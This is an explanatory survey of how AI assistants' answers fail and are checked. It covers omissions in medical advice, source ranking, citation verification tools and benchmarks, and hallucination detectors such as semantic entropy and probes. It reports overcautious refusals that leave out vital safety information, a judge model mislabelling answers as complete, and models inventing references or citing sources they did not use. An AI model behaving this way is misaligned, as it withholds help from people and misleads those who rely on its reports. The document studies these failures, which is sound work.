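An evaluation can miss omissions even when it scores answers for them. Gemini 3 Flash, the primary judge, scored all the answers with a general rubric. Claude Opus 4.6 scored a subset using a structured procedure that Gringras designed, which included checking six to eight critical actions per scenario, such as giving a taper schedule or warning about seizures. Among the answers that both models scored, the structured evaluation found some omission harm in 551. Gemini gave 477 of those (86.6%) an omission score of zero. Cohen's kappa between the two was 0.014, almost exactly chance agreement.

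Two physicians who graded 100 answers with the same rubric agreed with Gemini about as well as they agreed with each other, which suggests that Gemini is not a poor judge. Gringras blames the rubric, which gives a refusal a score of at most 1 if it refers the user to help they can act on. The 86.6% is better read as a measure of how much the verdict depends on the instructions than as Gemini's error rate.

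The structured scores also have weaknesses. Claude Opus graded its own answers as well as those of competing models. Of the 785 structured scores, 540 came from a pilot run, although the registered plan excluded pilot data. Apart from a few controls, Gringras kept only scenarios that had triggered cautious behaviour in at least four models during the pilots, so the scores don't estimate how often assistants leave out vital information in everyday use.

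### Remedies

A company can rank sources so that its search prefers sites with good records and drops known propaganda. The evidence for this is encouraging but indirect. Vykopal and colleagues found that Perplexity cited about 6 sources per chat and GPT-5 about 20, and that 86% of Perplexity's rated sources were credible, compared with 71% of GPT-5's. When GPT-5 used its slower "thinking" mode, the share of credible sources was 85.8%, compared with 69.8% without it, and the share of unreliable sources was 0.4%, compared with 2.2%. But GPT-5 switched modes automatically and used "thinking" in only 58 of 600 chats, so the researchers couldn't tell how much of the difference the mode caused. They also scored the sources and the support for each claim, not whether the answers were true.

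A stricter option is to let the assistant search only a curated collection. Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* calls this the most promising current approach to automated fact-checking, but warns that such a collection must cover many topics, stay up to date and handle conflicting evidence. An airline with a few hundred help pages can meet these requirements much more easily than a general search engine.

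For old sources, the company can store a date with every page and set an expiry rule for each kind of fact. A page about fares might expire whenever the fares change, while a page about the discovery of penicillin could stay for decades. The date of the last edit isn't enough, since someone may correct a spelling mistake without checking whether the information is still current. Expiry rules would have caught the bird flu article, but they wouldn't catch a new page that repeats outdated information.

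An assistant can also search for evidence against its draft answer. In the *Le Point* case, a search for reports of a fake video might have found the correction. Mike Caulfield, a digital literacy expert whom NPR interviewed, recommends asking a chatbot to look at the evidence and sources again. He finds that the second answer is usually better, though this is one expert's experience rather than a measured effect. The method depends on someone having published a correction. AI tools give inaccurate answers more often where there are many questionable sources and few reliable ones, according to a working paper by Morgan Wack of the University of Zurich that NPR describes.

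A model may follow its sources even when it has information that conflicts with them. Mo and colleagues tried two remedies on a pair of small models. In one, a separate detector flagged implausible or dangerous evidence and passed its warning to the model. In the other, the model first answered from memory and then saw that answer alongside the trial reports. Both remedies made the models' reasoning more sceptical and slightly increased the number of "uncertain" answers, but the models still tended to follow the reports. Having the software remove a flagged source or withhold the answer would probably be safer than leaving the decision to the model.

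The natural remedy for omissions is a checklist of required content, like the critical actions in IatroBench. An airline's list for refund questions might contain the deadline, the documents needed and the fares that don't qualify. A checker would then flag any item missing from the answer. IatroBench's checklists also located the problem more precisely than an overall score could. Among actions that conflict with safety training, models completed 13.1 percentage points fewer for patients than for doctors, with no significant difference on the other actions.

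Experts need time to write checklists, and a model can still apply them badly. In 329 of IatroBench's structured evaluations, Claude Opus 4.6 chose a label that means the answer addressed every critical action. In 98 of those, it had also marked at least one action as missed.

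## What does a citation prove?

A company can keep a checklist of what an answer should contain. The customer who reads the answer has no checklist, but often has a citation, which is a link or bibliographic reference attached to a claim. On its own, a citation shows only that the model wrote something in the form of a citation, even though it looks like proof. The chatbot reply that misled Jake Moffatt linked to a page that ruled out the refund the reply described.

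Finding out what a citation is worth means answering five questions, and each needs a different tool.

| Question | How to answer it | What a pass doesn't show |
|---|---|---|
| Does the source exist? | Request the link, or search scholarly databases | That the reference describes it correctly |
| Are its details right? | Compare title, authors, year and venue with the database record | That the source backs the claim |
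| Does it support the claim? | Have a person, an entailment model or an LLM judge read the source | That the source is right |
| Is it reliable? | Check the publisher's record, the date and the kind of study | That this particular statement is true |
| Did the model use it? | Change or remove the source and run the model again | That the answer is true |

*When fluency outpaces provenance*, a paper on health misinformation, makes much the same distinctions and points out that citations, as usually displayed, often establish only whether the source exists, and sometimes don't establish even that.

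### Checking that a source exists

Software checks a web link by requesting the page and reading the status code that the server returns. A code of 404 means that the server has no such page. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) separates invented addresses from pages that have disappeared by looking up each dead link in the Wayback Machine, a public archive of old web pages. It counts a dead link as stale if the archive has a copy and as invented if it has none. The archive has gaps, so some real pages were probably counted as invented.

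A bibliographic reference takes more work, because it may have no link and because small differences in wording are normal. Zhao, Tang and Qian (2026), in *Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?*, used a pipeline with four steps:

1. Split the reference into title, authors, venue (the journal or conference), year and DOI, the permanent identifier that publishers give to articles.
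2. Look up the DOI in Crossref, a registry of these identifiers. Then search for the title in both Crossref and Semantic Scholar, a large index of papers, and keep up to five candidates from each.
3. Score each candidate for its similarity to the reference.
4. Turn the score into a label.

The score is a weighted sum:

s = 0.60t + 0.20a + 0.15y + 0.05v

Here t is the similarity of the titles, a the overlap in authors' last names, y the agreement in year and v the similarity of the venues, each on a scale from 0 to 1. The value of y is 1 if the years match, 0.5 if they differ by one, and 0 otherwise. A reference is labeled "existing" if its score is at least 0.85, "unresolved" if it is from 0.60 up to 0.85, and "fabricated" if it is lower or if there are no candidates. Zhao and colleagues chose 0.85 because candidates above it were consistently the right paper, and 0.60 because candidates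 below it typically shared only generic words with the reference.

The next table applies the formula to four made-up references.

| Reference | t | a | y | v | Score | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real paper, year off by one, venue abbreviated | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.895 | Existing |
| Real paper, year wrong by five | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.85 | Existing |
| Real paper, wrong authors | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.80 | Unresolved |
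| Invented paper that resembles a real one | 0.7 | 0 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.58 | Fabricated |

A paper cited with a badly wrong year still passes as existing, because "existing" means only that there is such a paper. A company that also cares about the details has to compare the fields one by one.

Zhao and colleagues checked 100 of the labels by hand. They confirmed 31 of the 32 "existing" labels and couldn't settle the other one. They also confirmed 29 of the 33 "fabricated" labels. Of the 35 "unresolved" references, 16 were fabricated, 4 were real, and 15 remained uncertain. They found no fabricated references labeled "existing", but with only 32 such labels checked, up to about 9% of references with that label could still be fabricated (at 95% confidence). Between 36% and 61% of the references in the full study were "unresolved", far too many for most companies to look up by hand.

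### Invented sources

Models invent references most often when they write them from memory. Zhao and colleagues gave four models 144 research questions and no search tool. Under the plain prompt, the study's checking pipeline could confirm 38% of Claude Sonnet's references, 24% of GPT-4o's, and fewer than 10% of those from two small open-weight models. When the prompt asked for papers from a recent period, Claude Sonnet's share fell to 12% and GPT-4o's to 2%. Nearly all the references had a year within the requested period, so a format check would have found few problems.

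*GHOSTCITE* (Xu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger test of 13 models across 40 fields of computer science. The share of invalid references ranged from 14% for DeepSeek's model to 95% for Tencent's. It also rose with the claimed year of publication, from 28% for papers supposedly published in 2000 to 99% for 2025. Users who ask these models for the latest research are therefore the most likely to get invalid references.

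Assistants that search the web do better, but they still invent links. Rao and colleagues tested ten commercial models and agents from 2024 and 2025 and found that between 3% and 13% of their links were invented. Deep research agents, which run many searches and then write a long report, invented 10.7% of their links, compared with 4.8% for ordinary models with search. The agents' average mostly reflects Google's agent, which supplied nearly three-quarters of their links and invented 13.3% of its own. OpenAI's agent invented 3.5%.

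The dead links also suggest where the addresses came from. About two-thirds of those from OpenAI's agent were stale, as one would expect from a system that visits real pages and sometimes relies on an old index. All the dead links from four of OpenAI's ordinary search models were invented. Rao and colleagues think those models may have been composing addresses instead of taking them from search results, though they couldn't inspect the systems to confirm it.

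Dead links are the easiest fault in this section to fix. Rao and colleagues wrote an 83-line link checker and let three newer models call it while they answered 435 questions. The share of dead links fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The fix depends on the model acting on the checker's warnings. GPT-5 nano, a much smaller model, kept proposing addresses that the checker had already flagged. The checker couldn't classify up to a fifth of the links, mainly because of paywalls and sites that block automated visitors.

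Database searches can also mislead because an invented reference can acquire a record of its own. Xu and colleagues found a reference to a 2018 article on hardware security that appears in Google Scholar because several papers cite it, although the journal's archive contains no such article. They also found a garbled title for a real paper, AugMix, in 16 conference papers. The error probably came from a website's "cite" button, which returned the wrong title. A checker that treats any match as proof will pass errors like these once enough people have copied them.

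### CiteAudit and CiteCheck

Two systems from 2026 check a reference's details as well as its existence. *CiteAudit* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) divides the work among five agents. An extractor reads the references from a PDF, and a memory agent checks whether the system has already verified them. If not, a web search agent gathers evidence and a judge compares the fields. When that evidence isn't enough, a scholar agent fetches the official record and the judge tries again. The verdict is "real" or "fake". A single mismatched field makes a reference "fake", though the system tolerates some variations, such as a preprint's later move to a journal.

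*CITECHECK* (Khajavi, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2026) instead uses three labels: an exact match, a minor error (a real paper with a wrong detail) and a major error (no such paper). The system searches the indexes Crossref, Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex, and tries a general web search only if those fail. A language model then compares the reference with the best candidate and scores the match from 0 to 10. Scores of 7.25 or more count as exact matches, and scores below 1.25 count as major errors. The team chose both thresholds using a separate set of 190 references. If a link leads to a real paper with a very different title, a second model reviews the case, because fabricated references sometimes include genuine links.

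| | CiteAudit | CiteCheck |
|---|---|---|
| A real paper with one wrong author | "Fake" | "Minor" |
| Test material | 3,356 references from real manuscripts, 467 of them faulty | 792 physics references, about two-thirds with planted errors |
| Accuracy | 94.9% | 88.9% |

The accuracy figures don't show that CiteAudit is better. It had two labels to choose from while CiteCheck had three, and a program that accepted every reference would have scored 86% on CiteAudit's test. CiteAudit's detection rates are more informative. It caught 95% of the faulty references and wrongly flagged 5% of the real ones. CiteCheck's F1 was 98.3% for papers that don't exist but only 81.7% for minor errors, where it had to separate a wrong author from a harmless abbreviation. Khajavi and colleagues also had favourable material, because a single small model, GPT-4o-mini, introduced all the errors and most of the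 physics papers are in one well-indexed preprint archive.

CiteAudit's memory could let some errors through. It immediately accepts a reference, without comparing the fields, if the reference's numerical representation has a cosine similarity above 0.92 to that of a verified one. A copy of a verified reference with one author changed might well exceed that threshold.

### Language models as judges of references

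Asking a language model whether a reference is real is a poor substitute for checking databases. Xu and colleagues gave each of the same 13 models 50 valid and 50 invalid references, and average accuracy was 38%, worse than guessing. Only Baidu's ERNIE beat chance, with 56%. It rejected all 50 invalid references, but also 44 of the 50 valid ones.

A judge that knew nothing would average 50%, so a result this far below chance needs an explanation. The models rejected 70% of the valid references and only 46% of the invalid ones, so something about the material pushed them towards the wrong answer. All the references came from published papers, and the invalid ones had already got past peer reviewers. The labels may have contributed too. Xu and colleagues' software checks only titles, but they asked the models whether the title, authors, year and venue were all accurate. A real paper listed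 with the wrong year could therefore be valid in the answer key but deserve rejection under the prompt. Web search, which the team switched on through a third-party service, also may not have worked as it does in the companies' own products.

Stronger models have since done far better. *HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) introduces a benchmark of 2,526 references with 14 kinds of error, from made-up DOIs to titles that differ from the real one by a word or two. The table shows results from its main public set. The last column follows from the other two by Bayes' rule, assuming that 2% of references are faulty.

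| Checker | Faulty references caught | Real references flagged | Flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| DOI lookup alone | 22% | 4% | 9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 48% | 5% | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91% | 15% | 11% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 92% | 16% | 10% |
| GPT-5.1 | 84% | 41% | 4% |
| GPT-5.1 with database searches | 97% | 48% | 4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 91% | 70% | 3% |
| bibtex-updater, then Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99% | 4% | 35% |

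Claude Opus 4.7 had no search tool in this test, yet it would judge about 88% of references correctly if half were faulty. The claim that language models can't judge references is out of date. The main obstacle now is false alarms, as it is for groundedness checkers when errors are rare. With one faulty reference in fifty, 11% of Opus 4.7's flags would be correct, rising to about 40% with one in ten.

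Giving a model access to databases helped less than one might expect. GPT-5.1 caught more faulty references when it could search them, but it tended to flag a reference as soon as any one database lacked it, and every database lacks some real papers. The system in the last row of the table avoids this by running a rule-based program first and sending only the uncertain cases to the language model. Kim and colleagues developed that program, bibtex-updater, alongside the benchmark, so they present the result as an upper limit.

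On papers from 2024 and 2025, GPT-5.1's false positive rate rose from 41% to 76%, apparently because it treated unfamiliar papers as fake, while the two Claude models stayed about as accurate on real papers as before. The same model can also change without notice. Claude Opus 4.7 wrongly flagged 7% of the real references when the team ran it in May 2026 and 15% in September.

CiteAudit's results show that a model can do well on planted errors and poorly on real manuscripts. GPT-5.2 was right on 96.5% of a set with planted errors and flagged none of the genuine references. On references from real manuscripts, its accuracy was 55.9%, and it flagged almost half of the genuine ones. Claude Sonnet 4.5's accuracy rose from 44.3% on the planted set to 74.0% on the real manuscripts. A company that chose between these two models by their scores on the planted errors would have picked the worse one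 for real papers, although Shi and colleagues see the two test sets as consistent with each other.

### Citation precision and recall

None of these tools opens the source to see whether it backs the claim. For that, researchers usually report two measures. Citation recall is the share of an answer's sentences that their citations fully support. Citation precision is the share of the citations that support the sentence they belong to. Take an airline's reply with three sentences:

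- "We offer reduced bereavement fares" cites the bereavement page and the general fares page, and both confirm it.
- "You can apply up to 90 days after your trip" cites the bereavement page, which rules this out.
- "You will need a copy of the death certificate" has no citation.

One sentence out of three has full support, so recall is 33%. Two of the three citations support their sentence, so precision is 67%. If the airline deletes the bad citation but leaves the false sentence, precision rises to 100% and recall stays at 33%. A company that reports only precision can improve its score by deleting bad citations, even if it leaves the false sentences in.

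Both measures depend on which sentences a citation covers, and answers seldom make this clear. One common rule assigns a citation at the end of a passage to all the uncited sentences before it. In the Air Canada reply, the false claim came after the link, so this rule would have left the claim with no citation to check.

### Real sources, wrong claims

A real paper can be cited for something it did not find. *How Are Citations Wrong?* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) sorts such errors into nine types. Some are simple, such as a changed number or a reversed finding. Others take careful reading to notice, as when a result about one social network is cited as a claim about social media in general, or when the source supports only half of the sentence.

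A citation can pass an existence check and still mislead badly, as examples from the published literature show. One survey reported how many focus groups other researchers had used, and later papers cited it as *recommending* a number. The researchers who conducted the survey checked 205 articles that cited it and found this kind of misreading in about half. Thousands of unrelated studies, including some on electronics, cited a paper about the mating behaviour of moths because of a fault in the system that resolves DOIs.

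Liu and colleagues then gave eight language models 1,453 citations, each with the relevant passage from the source. The models were good at deciding whether a citation was right. With reasoning switched on, GPT-6.1-sol had an average F1 of 93% across the two classes and Claude Sonnet 5.5 had 92%. They were much worse at naming the type of error, with averages of 59% and 47% across ten classes. Sometimes a model silently corrected a wrong name or garbled term and then judged the corrected version.

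The right-or-wrong scores are probably higher than a company would see in practice. Annotators wrote most of the errors on purpose, and in 45% of the wrong citations the passage contained nothing to support the claim, which was the easiest type of error to spot. The models also received the right passage. A real checker has to find it first, perhaps in a 40-page report, and has the same difficulties selecting evidence as groundedness checkers do.

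### Deep research agents

In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) tested the links in full reports written by 14 models that had web search. For each claim and its link, software checked whether the page opened. An LLM judge then decided whether the page was on the right topic and whether it supported the specific facts in the claim. The table shows six of the models.

| Model | Link works | Page on topic | Page supports claim |
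|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 99% | 96% | 77% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 99% | 91% | 69% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98% | 92% | 59% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94% | 81% | 49% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 94% | 48% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99% | 87% | 39% |

These reports often don't deserve the trust a reader would reasonably give them after clicking a few links and finding working pages on the right subject. GPT-5.4 had the most reliable links among the commercial models, yet fewer than half of its citations supported the claim.

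The more the models searched, the less often their citations supported their claims. GPT-5.4's rate was 79% with at most 2 tool calls, 46% with 10, and 17% with 150. Claude Opus 4.6's rate fell less, from 80% to 58%. Onweller and colleagues at the consultancy PwC suspect that the models mix up which fact came from which page. Another possible reason is that reports based on more searches contain more specific claims, which are easier to get wrong.

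The absolute figures should be treated with some caution because the team reviewed only 50 to 100 of the judge's verdicts by hand, and the judge counted uncertain cases as failures. The software also assigned a closing citation to every uncited sentence before it, so a model would lose marks on those sentences if the link supported only the last one. Onweller and colleagues call the measure factual accuracy, which could mislead readers because it measures citation support.

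### Medicine and law

Bad citations can do the most harm in medicine and law. The SourceCheckup project tested whether cited sources supported the medical statements in models' answers. According to *When fluency outpaces provenance*, it found that answers with valid links weren't always fully supported, even when the model retrieved documents first. Dead links are also unusually common in medicine. In Rao and colleagues' largest test, 17% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's links on healthcare and medicine failed to open, compared with 4% in mathematics. Patients would struggle to notice bad citations, since many have neither access to medical databases nor the training to understand them.

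*Hallucination-Free?* (2024), an audit by Magesh and colleagues, examined three paid legal research tools: Lexis+ AI from LexisNexis, and Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research and Ask Practical Law AI from Thomson Reuters. LexisNexis had advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations", but the audit found hallucinated answers from both Lexis+ AI and Westlaw. The advertisement could still be true in a narrow sense, because it describes the linked citations and not the sentences around them. A link to a real judgment guarantees that the case exists, but the case may have decided something other than what it is cited for. *Hallucination-Free?* notes that marketing material often leaves "hallucination" undefined, so a law firm can't tell which of these errors the vendor claims to have removed. The products have changed since 2024, so the audit is better evidence about that kind of promise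 than about today's versions.

### How well people cite

Bad citations are much older than language models. *Accuracy of cited “facts” in medical research articles* opens with a warning from F. J. Ingelfinger, a former editor of *The New England Journal of Medicine*, that the sources behind medicine's reference numbers may be "misquoted, inapplicable, unreliable and occasionally even imaginary". In *Quotation accuracy in medical journal articles*, Jergas and Baethge (2015) combined 28 studies comparing citations with their sources and estimated that 25.4% of citations contained an error and 11.9% contained a major one. Estimates of the total error rate varied considerably between studies, but the lowest was 6.7%.

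By that standard, the best model in Onweller and colleagues' test, with 23% of its citations unsupported, appears to cite about as accurately as a medical author. The comparison is loose, because an LLM judge marked the models and people marked the journal articles, using different definitions of an error. Still, it suggests that a company shouldn't expect perfect citation support from an assistant when specialists writing for peer-reviewed journals don't achieve it.

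People and models differ more in how often they invent sources. In 2.2 million references from computer science papers published between 2020 and 2025, Xu and colleagues confirmed 739 invalid ones, or about 1 in 3,000. Some of the 739 may have come from language models. Their method misses errors that leave the title intact, so the true rate is higher, but it is still far below the rates for models that write references from memory. Sixteen research assistants spent about a month checking the 2,530 references that the software had flagged.

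### Sources that fit, and sources the model used

A citation can pass every test so far even if its source is unreliable, out of date or unsuited to the reader, like the propaganda, old news articles and prescription rules described earlier. For a medical source, *When fluency outpaces provenance* lists what someone would have to check, including the study's design, its date and the population it covered. No reference checker described above assesses any of these.

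Finally, a citation does not prove that the model used the source. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) calls a citation faithful only if the cited document causally influenced the statement. A model can instead answer from memory, then look through the retrieved passages for one that agrees and cite it. *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (2026) describes such a citation as correct but unfaithful.

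A citation looks the same whether or not the assistant relied on the cited page, so it takes an experiment to tell. An airline could change the deadline on a test copy of its help page from 30 days to 45 and ask the question again. If the assistant still answers "30 days" and cites the page, that suggests it wasn't relying on the page. It may also have misread the page, so the airline would need to repeat the test with other facts and compare the results with answers to an unaltered page.

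Some training methods do little to encourage faithful citation. *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* examines three search agents, Search-R1, ReSearch and R-Search, whose developers rewarded them when the final answer matched a reference answer. The reward is the same whether the answer came from a document or from what the agent had already learned. In their papers, the developers report answer quality but not how many citations were faithful.

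A customer who wants to verify one sentence can use a page that supports it, however the model came to cite that page. But how the model chose the citation matters a great deal to the company that maintains the pages, because if the assistant answers from memory and adds links afterwards, correcting the help page may not correct the answer.

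## Can the model's own uncertainty reveal a confident falsehood?

When an assistant answers from memory, there may be no source to check the answer against, so the remaining evidence is in the model itself. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew. It gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but Kalai was born in the autumn. Each reply was a confident falsehood, and the disagreement between them showed that the model was guessing.

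Several detectors look for these signs of guessing. They need no source text, so a company can use them on questions that its documents don't cover. They work fairly well on errors that come from guessing, but much less well on a false answer that the model gives every time.

### Signals of doubt

The simplest signal is the model's stated confidence. The company asks the model how sure it is and gets a reply such as "90%". This works with any model and takes very little extra compute, but the model generates the number the same way it generates any other text, and the number need not match the real chance that the answer is right.

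Token probabilities are harder for a user to see but come directly from the model's calculations. A common summary is perplexity, where N is the number of tokens in the answer and p is the probability of each one:

Perplexity = e^(−(1/N) Σ ln p)

If the three tokens of an answer have probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, the perplexity is about 1.41. A perplexity of 1 means the model gave every token a probability of 1. In self-evaluation, a related method, the model reads its own answer and judges whether it is true, and the detector uses the probability the model gives the word "True" as the score.

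Token probabilities mix doubt about the facts with doubt about the wording. A model that always names Paris as the capital of France may still divide its probability between "Paris", "It's Paris" and "France's capital is Paris". Later training can also distort these probabilities. GPT-4's probabilities were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining, the first stage of training, but less so after reinforcement learning.

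SelfCheckGPT uses only the model's text output. It asks the model the same question several more times and checks whether the new answers support or contradict the first. If an airline's assistant gives a refund deadline of 30 days, and four out of five further replies give 90 days, the first answer gets a high risk score.

The last signal comes from a truth probe, which uses the model's hidden states. Groundedness probes use them too, but a truth probe has no sources to compare with the answer. To build one, researchers ask a model questions with known answers, record its hidden states as it replies, and train a small classifier to separate the right answers from the wrong ones. The company needs labelled examples and access to the model's hidden states.

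### Semantic entropy for ten answers

Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, proposed a way to measure doubt about meaning and ignore differences in wording. The method has three steps:

1. Ask the model the same question several times, with some randomness in its choice of words.
2. Group the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each one implies the other, which a language model can judge.
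3. Calculate how widely the answers spread over the groups.

The formula for the third step is:

SE = −Σ P(c) ln P(c)

P(c) is the probability of meaning c, and the sum runs over all the meanings found. The full method calculates P(c) from token probabilities. A simpler version, which performs about as well, uses the share of answers in each group.

Suppose an airline asks its assistant ten times how long customers have to claim a refund. Five answers give 30 days, three give 90 days, and two state that there is no deadline. Then:

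SE = −(0.5 ln 0.5 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.2 ln 0.2) = 0.347 + 0.361 + 0.322 ≈ 1.03 nats

A nat is the unit of entropy when the formula uses natural logarithms. Ten answers score zero nats if they all have the same meaning, and the maximum of ln 10, or about 2.30, if each has a different meaning.

If all ten answers give 90 days and the real deadline is 30, the score is still zero. Semantic entropy measures how much the answers differ in meaning, so it cannot detect a falsehood that the model repeats every time. Farquhar and colleagues designed the method for "confabulations", which they define as claims that are both wrong and arbitrary, and they exclude errors that a model has learned from bad training data.

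Retrieval can produce consistent errors too. An assistant that fetches the same outdated help page each time will probably give the same outdated deadline each time. Its semantic entropy will then be low, and a groundedness checker will also miss the error.

The method can also raise false alarms when it groups answers too strictly. Asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, a model answered "1998" in some samples and "1 October 1998" in others. Both were acceptable, but the software put them in separate groups and treated the model as uncertain.

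Long answers need extra steps, because two biographies of the same person may cover different facts without disagreeing. Farquhar and colleagues used software to extract 150 factual claims from 21 biographies written by GPT-4, and to write questions that each claim would answer. GPT-4 then answered each question three more times, and the software compared these answers with the original claim. The resulting scores separated true claims from false ones better than asking GPT-4 whether each claim was likely to be true. The Air Canada reply would also have needed checking claim by claim, since only some of its claims were false.

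### Errors that show no hesitation

The blind spot matters more if more errors are consistent. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) counted an error as self-consistent if a model's main answer was wrong and 15 further samples all had the same meaning. They tested nine Qwen and Llama models, with 1 billion to 72 billion parameters, on science and trivia questions. Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors, but about as many self-consistent errors, or slightly more. As models improve, repeated sampling may therefore miss a growing share of their remaining errors.

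The next table shows how well the detectors separated each kind of error from correct answers. The ranges cover four models and two datasets.

| Detector | AUROC, inconsistent errors | AUROC, self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| Token probabilities | 0.65–0.86 | 0.46–0.63 |
| Self-evaluation | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |
| Probe, tested on the dataset it learned from | 0.86–0.96 | 0.75–0.86 |
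| Probe, tested on the other dataset | 0.86–0.92 | 0.69–0.79 |

Semantic entropy was bound to fail on the second group, because Tan and colleagues selected errors that didn't vary across repeated answers. Some correct answers do vary, so the detector can rank them as riskier than the errors, which explains the scores below 0.5. The probes' scores also fell but stayed well above guessing, so hidden states evidently contain some information about errors that the model's repeated answers don't reveal.

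Tan and colleagues improved detection further by having a second model read each answer and training a probe on that model's hidden states. They did this because Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error. For answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a probe on Llama 3.1 70B alone had an AUROC of 0.87 on self-consistent errors, compared with 0.83 for a probe on Qwen itself. Like the observers in groundedness probes, the second model works with a closed assistant, but the score reflects what a different model has learned, not the assistant's own uncertainty.

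Other confident errors occur even though the model can give the right answer. To find them, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, first kept only the trivia and search questions that a model answered correctly six times out of six. They then asked the same questions in a slightly different setting and collected the wrong answers. Finally, they measured the model's certainty in each wrong answer, using the probability of its first token, the gap between the two most likely tokens, and semantic entropy.

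One setting was a message in the style of a child asking for help with a school project. The other introduced two students, Alice and Bob, and had Bob, the weaker one, answer Alice's questions in a test. The models were versions of Mistral, Llama and Gemma with 7 to 27 billion parameters. For each model, Simhi and colleagues chose the certainty threshold that best separated right answers from wrong ones.

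Between 10% and 40% of the wrong answers were above that threshold. Models trained to follow instructions were less well calibrated. The basic Mistral model gave about a fifth of its wrong answers a probability of at least 0.5, while the instruction-trained version gave about a fifth of its wrong answers a probability of at least 0.9. The confident errors also tended to recur across the two settings. For the basic Mistral model on trivia, 28% of the confident errors found in either setting appeared in both, compared with about 5% for random selections of errors.

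These rates are shares of the errors that models made despite knowing the answer, not of all errors or all answers. The Alice and Bob setting also makes errors harder to interpret, because a model continuing a story about a weak student may be answering as that student would. The child's message is closer to ordinary use. Simhi and colleagues deliberately excluded cases in which a model consistently holds a false belief, which are the errors that Tan and colleagues counted.

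In a follow-up paper, *HACK*, Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) found a similar range, 9% to 43%. To test whether the models had the right answers stored, they adjusted the internal activations to steer the models towards correct answers. This fixed up to 22% of the errors made despite knowledge, but less than 8% of the others. Some methods for preventing errors did well on average but failed disproportionately on high-certainty errors.

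### What OpenHalDet found

*OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest comparison of these detectors. It covers 16 detectors and 17 datasets, using the same answers from four open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. GPT-4o-mini labelled the answers as correct or false. The table shows the AUROC for some of the detectors, averaged over eight question-answering datasets.

| Detector | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.2 3B | Qwen3 8B | Qwen3 14B |
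|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.68 | 0.63 | 0.62 | 0.64 |
| Perplexity | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Self-evaluation | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.77 | 0.74 |
| SelfCheckGPT (entailment version) | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.59 | 0.59 |
| SAPLMA (probe) | 0.81 | 0.76 | 0.81 | 0.74 |
| MIND (probe) | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.78 |
| PRISM (probe) | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.71 |

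Stated confidence and semantic entropy were not much better than guessing. The best probes were clearly more useful, but CCS, which also uses hidden states, scored only 0.54 to 0.62. Results also varied by task. No detector scored above 0.70 on summaries for any of the four models, while SAPLMA reached 0.93 when Llama 3.1 8B was choosing software tools.

Semantic entropy did much better in the 2024 *Nature* paper than in OpenHalDet. Across 30 combinations of models and datasets, Farquhar and colleagues measured an average AUROC of 0.79 for semantic entropy, compared with 0.70 for self-evaluation and 0.69 for a simple probe. OpenHalDet ranks semantic entropy below most probes and often below stated confidence. Randomness settings can't explain the difference, because the two teams used similar ones, but several other factors might.

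The two evaluations used different questions. Farquhar and colleagues used only free-form questions and removed the supporting passages, because the models made too few errors when they had the passages. OpenHalDet's average includes two multiple-choice datasets and several in which the model reads a passage. A model may misread a passage the same way every time, and software that groups sentences by meaning may struggle with answers like "B" and "C".

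OpenHalDet also used fewer samples than the *Nature* paper, five per question instead of ten. Five answers allow only 7 combinations of group sizes, while ten allow 42, so five give a much coarser score. The sample count can't be the whole explanation, though, because SelfCheckGPT used the same five samples and scored 0.74 on Llama 3.1 8B, compared with 0.63 for semantic entropy.

SelfCheckGPT has the advantage of comparing the samples with the answer the user will see. If four samples give a deadline of 30 days and one gives 90, the semantic entropy is the same whichever answer the user sees. SelfCheckGPT would give the 90-day answer a much higher risk score than the 30-day answer.

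The models may also matter. The *Nature* paper's main tests used LLaMA 2, Falcon and an early Mistral model, and newer models may repeat the same answer more often after heavier training. To settle this, someone would have to run both sets of questions on the same models with the same number of samples.

The probes' advantage in OpenHalDet depends partly on their having been trained on 60% of each dataset and tested on another part of the same dataset. In the *Nature* paper, a probe lost accuracy when its training questions came from a different dataset, and the probes of Tan and colleagues mostly did too. A company without labelled answers to its own customers' questions should therefore expect a score below 0.82.

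### A consistency check on frontier models

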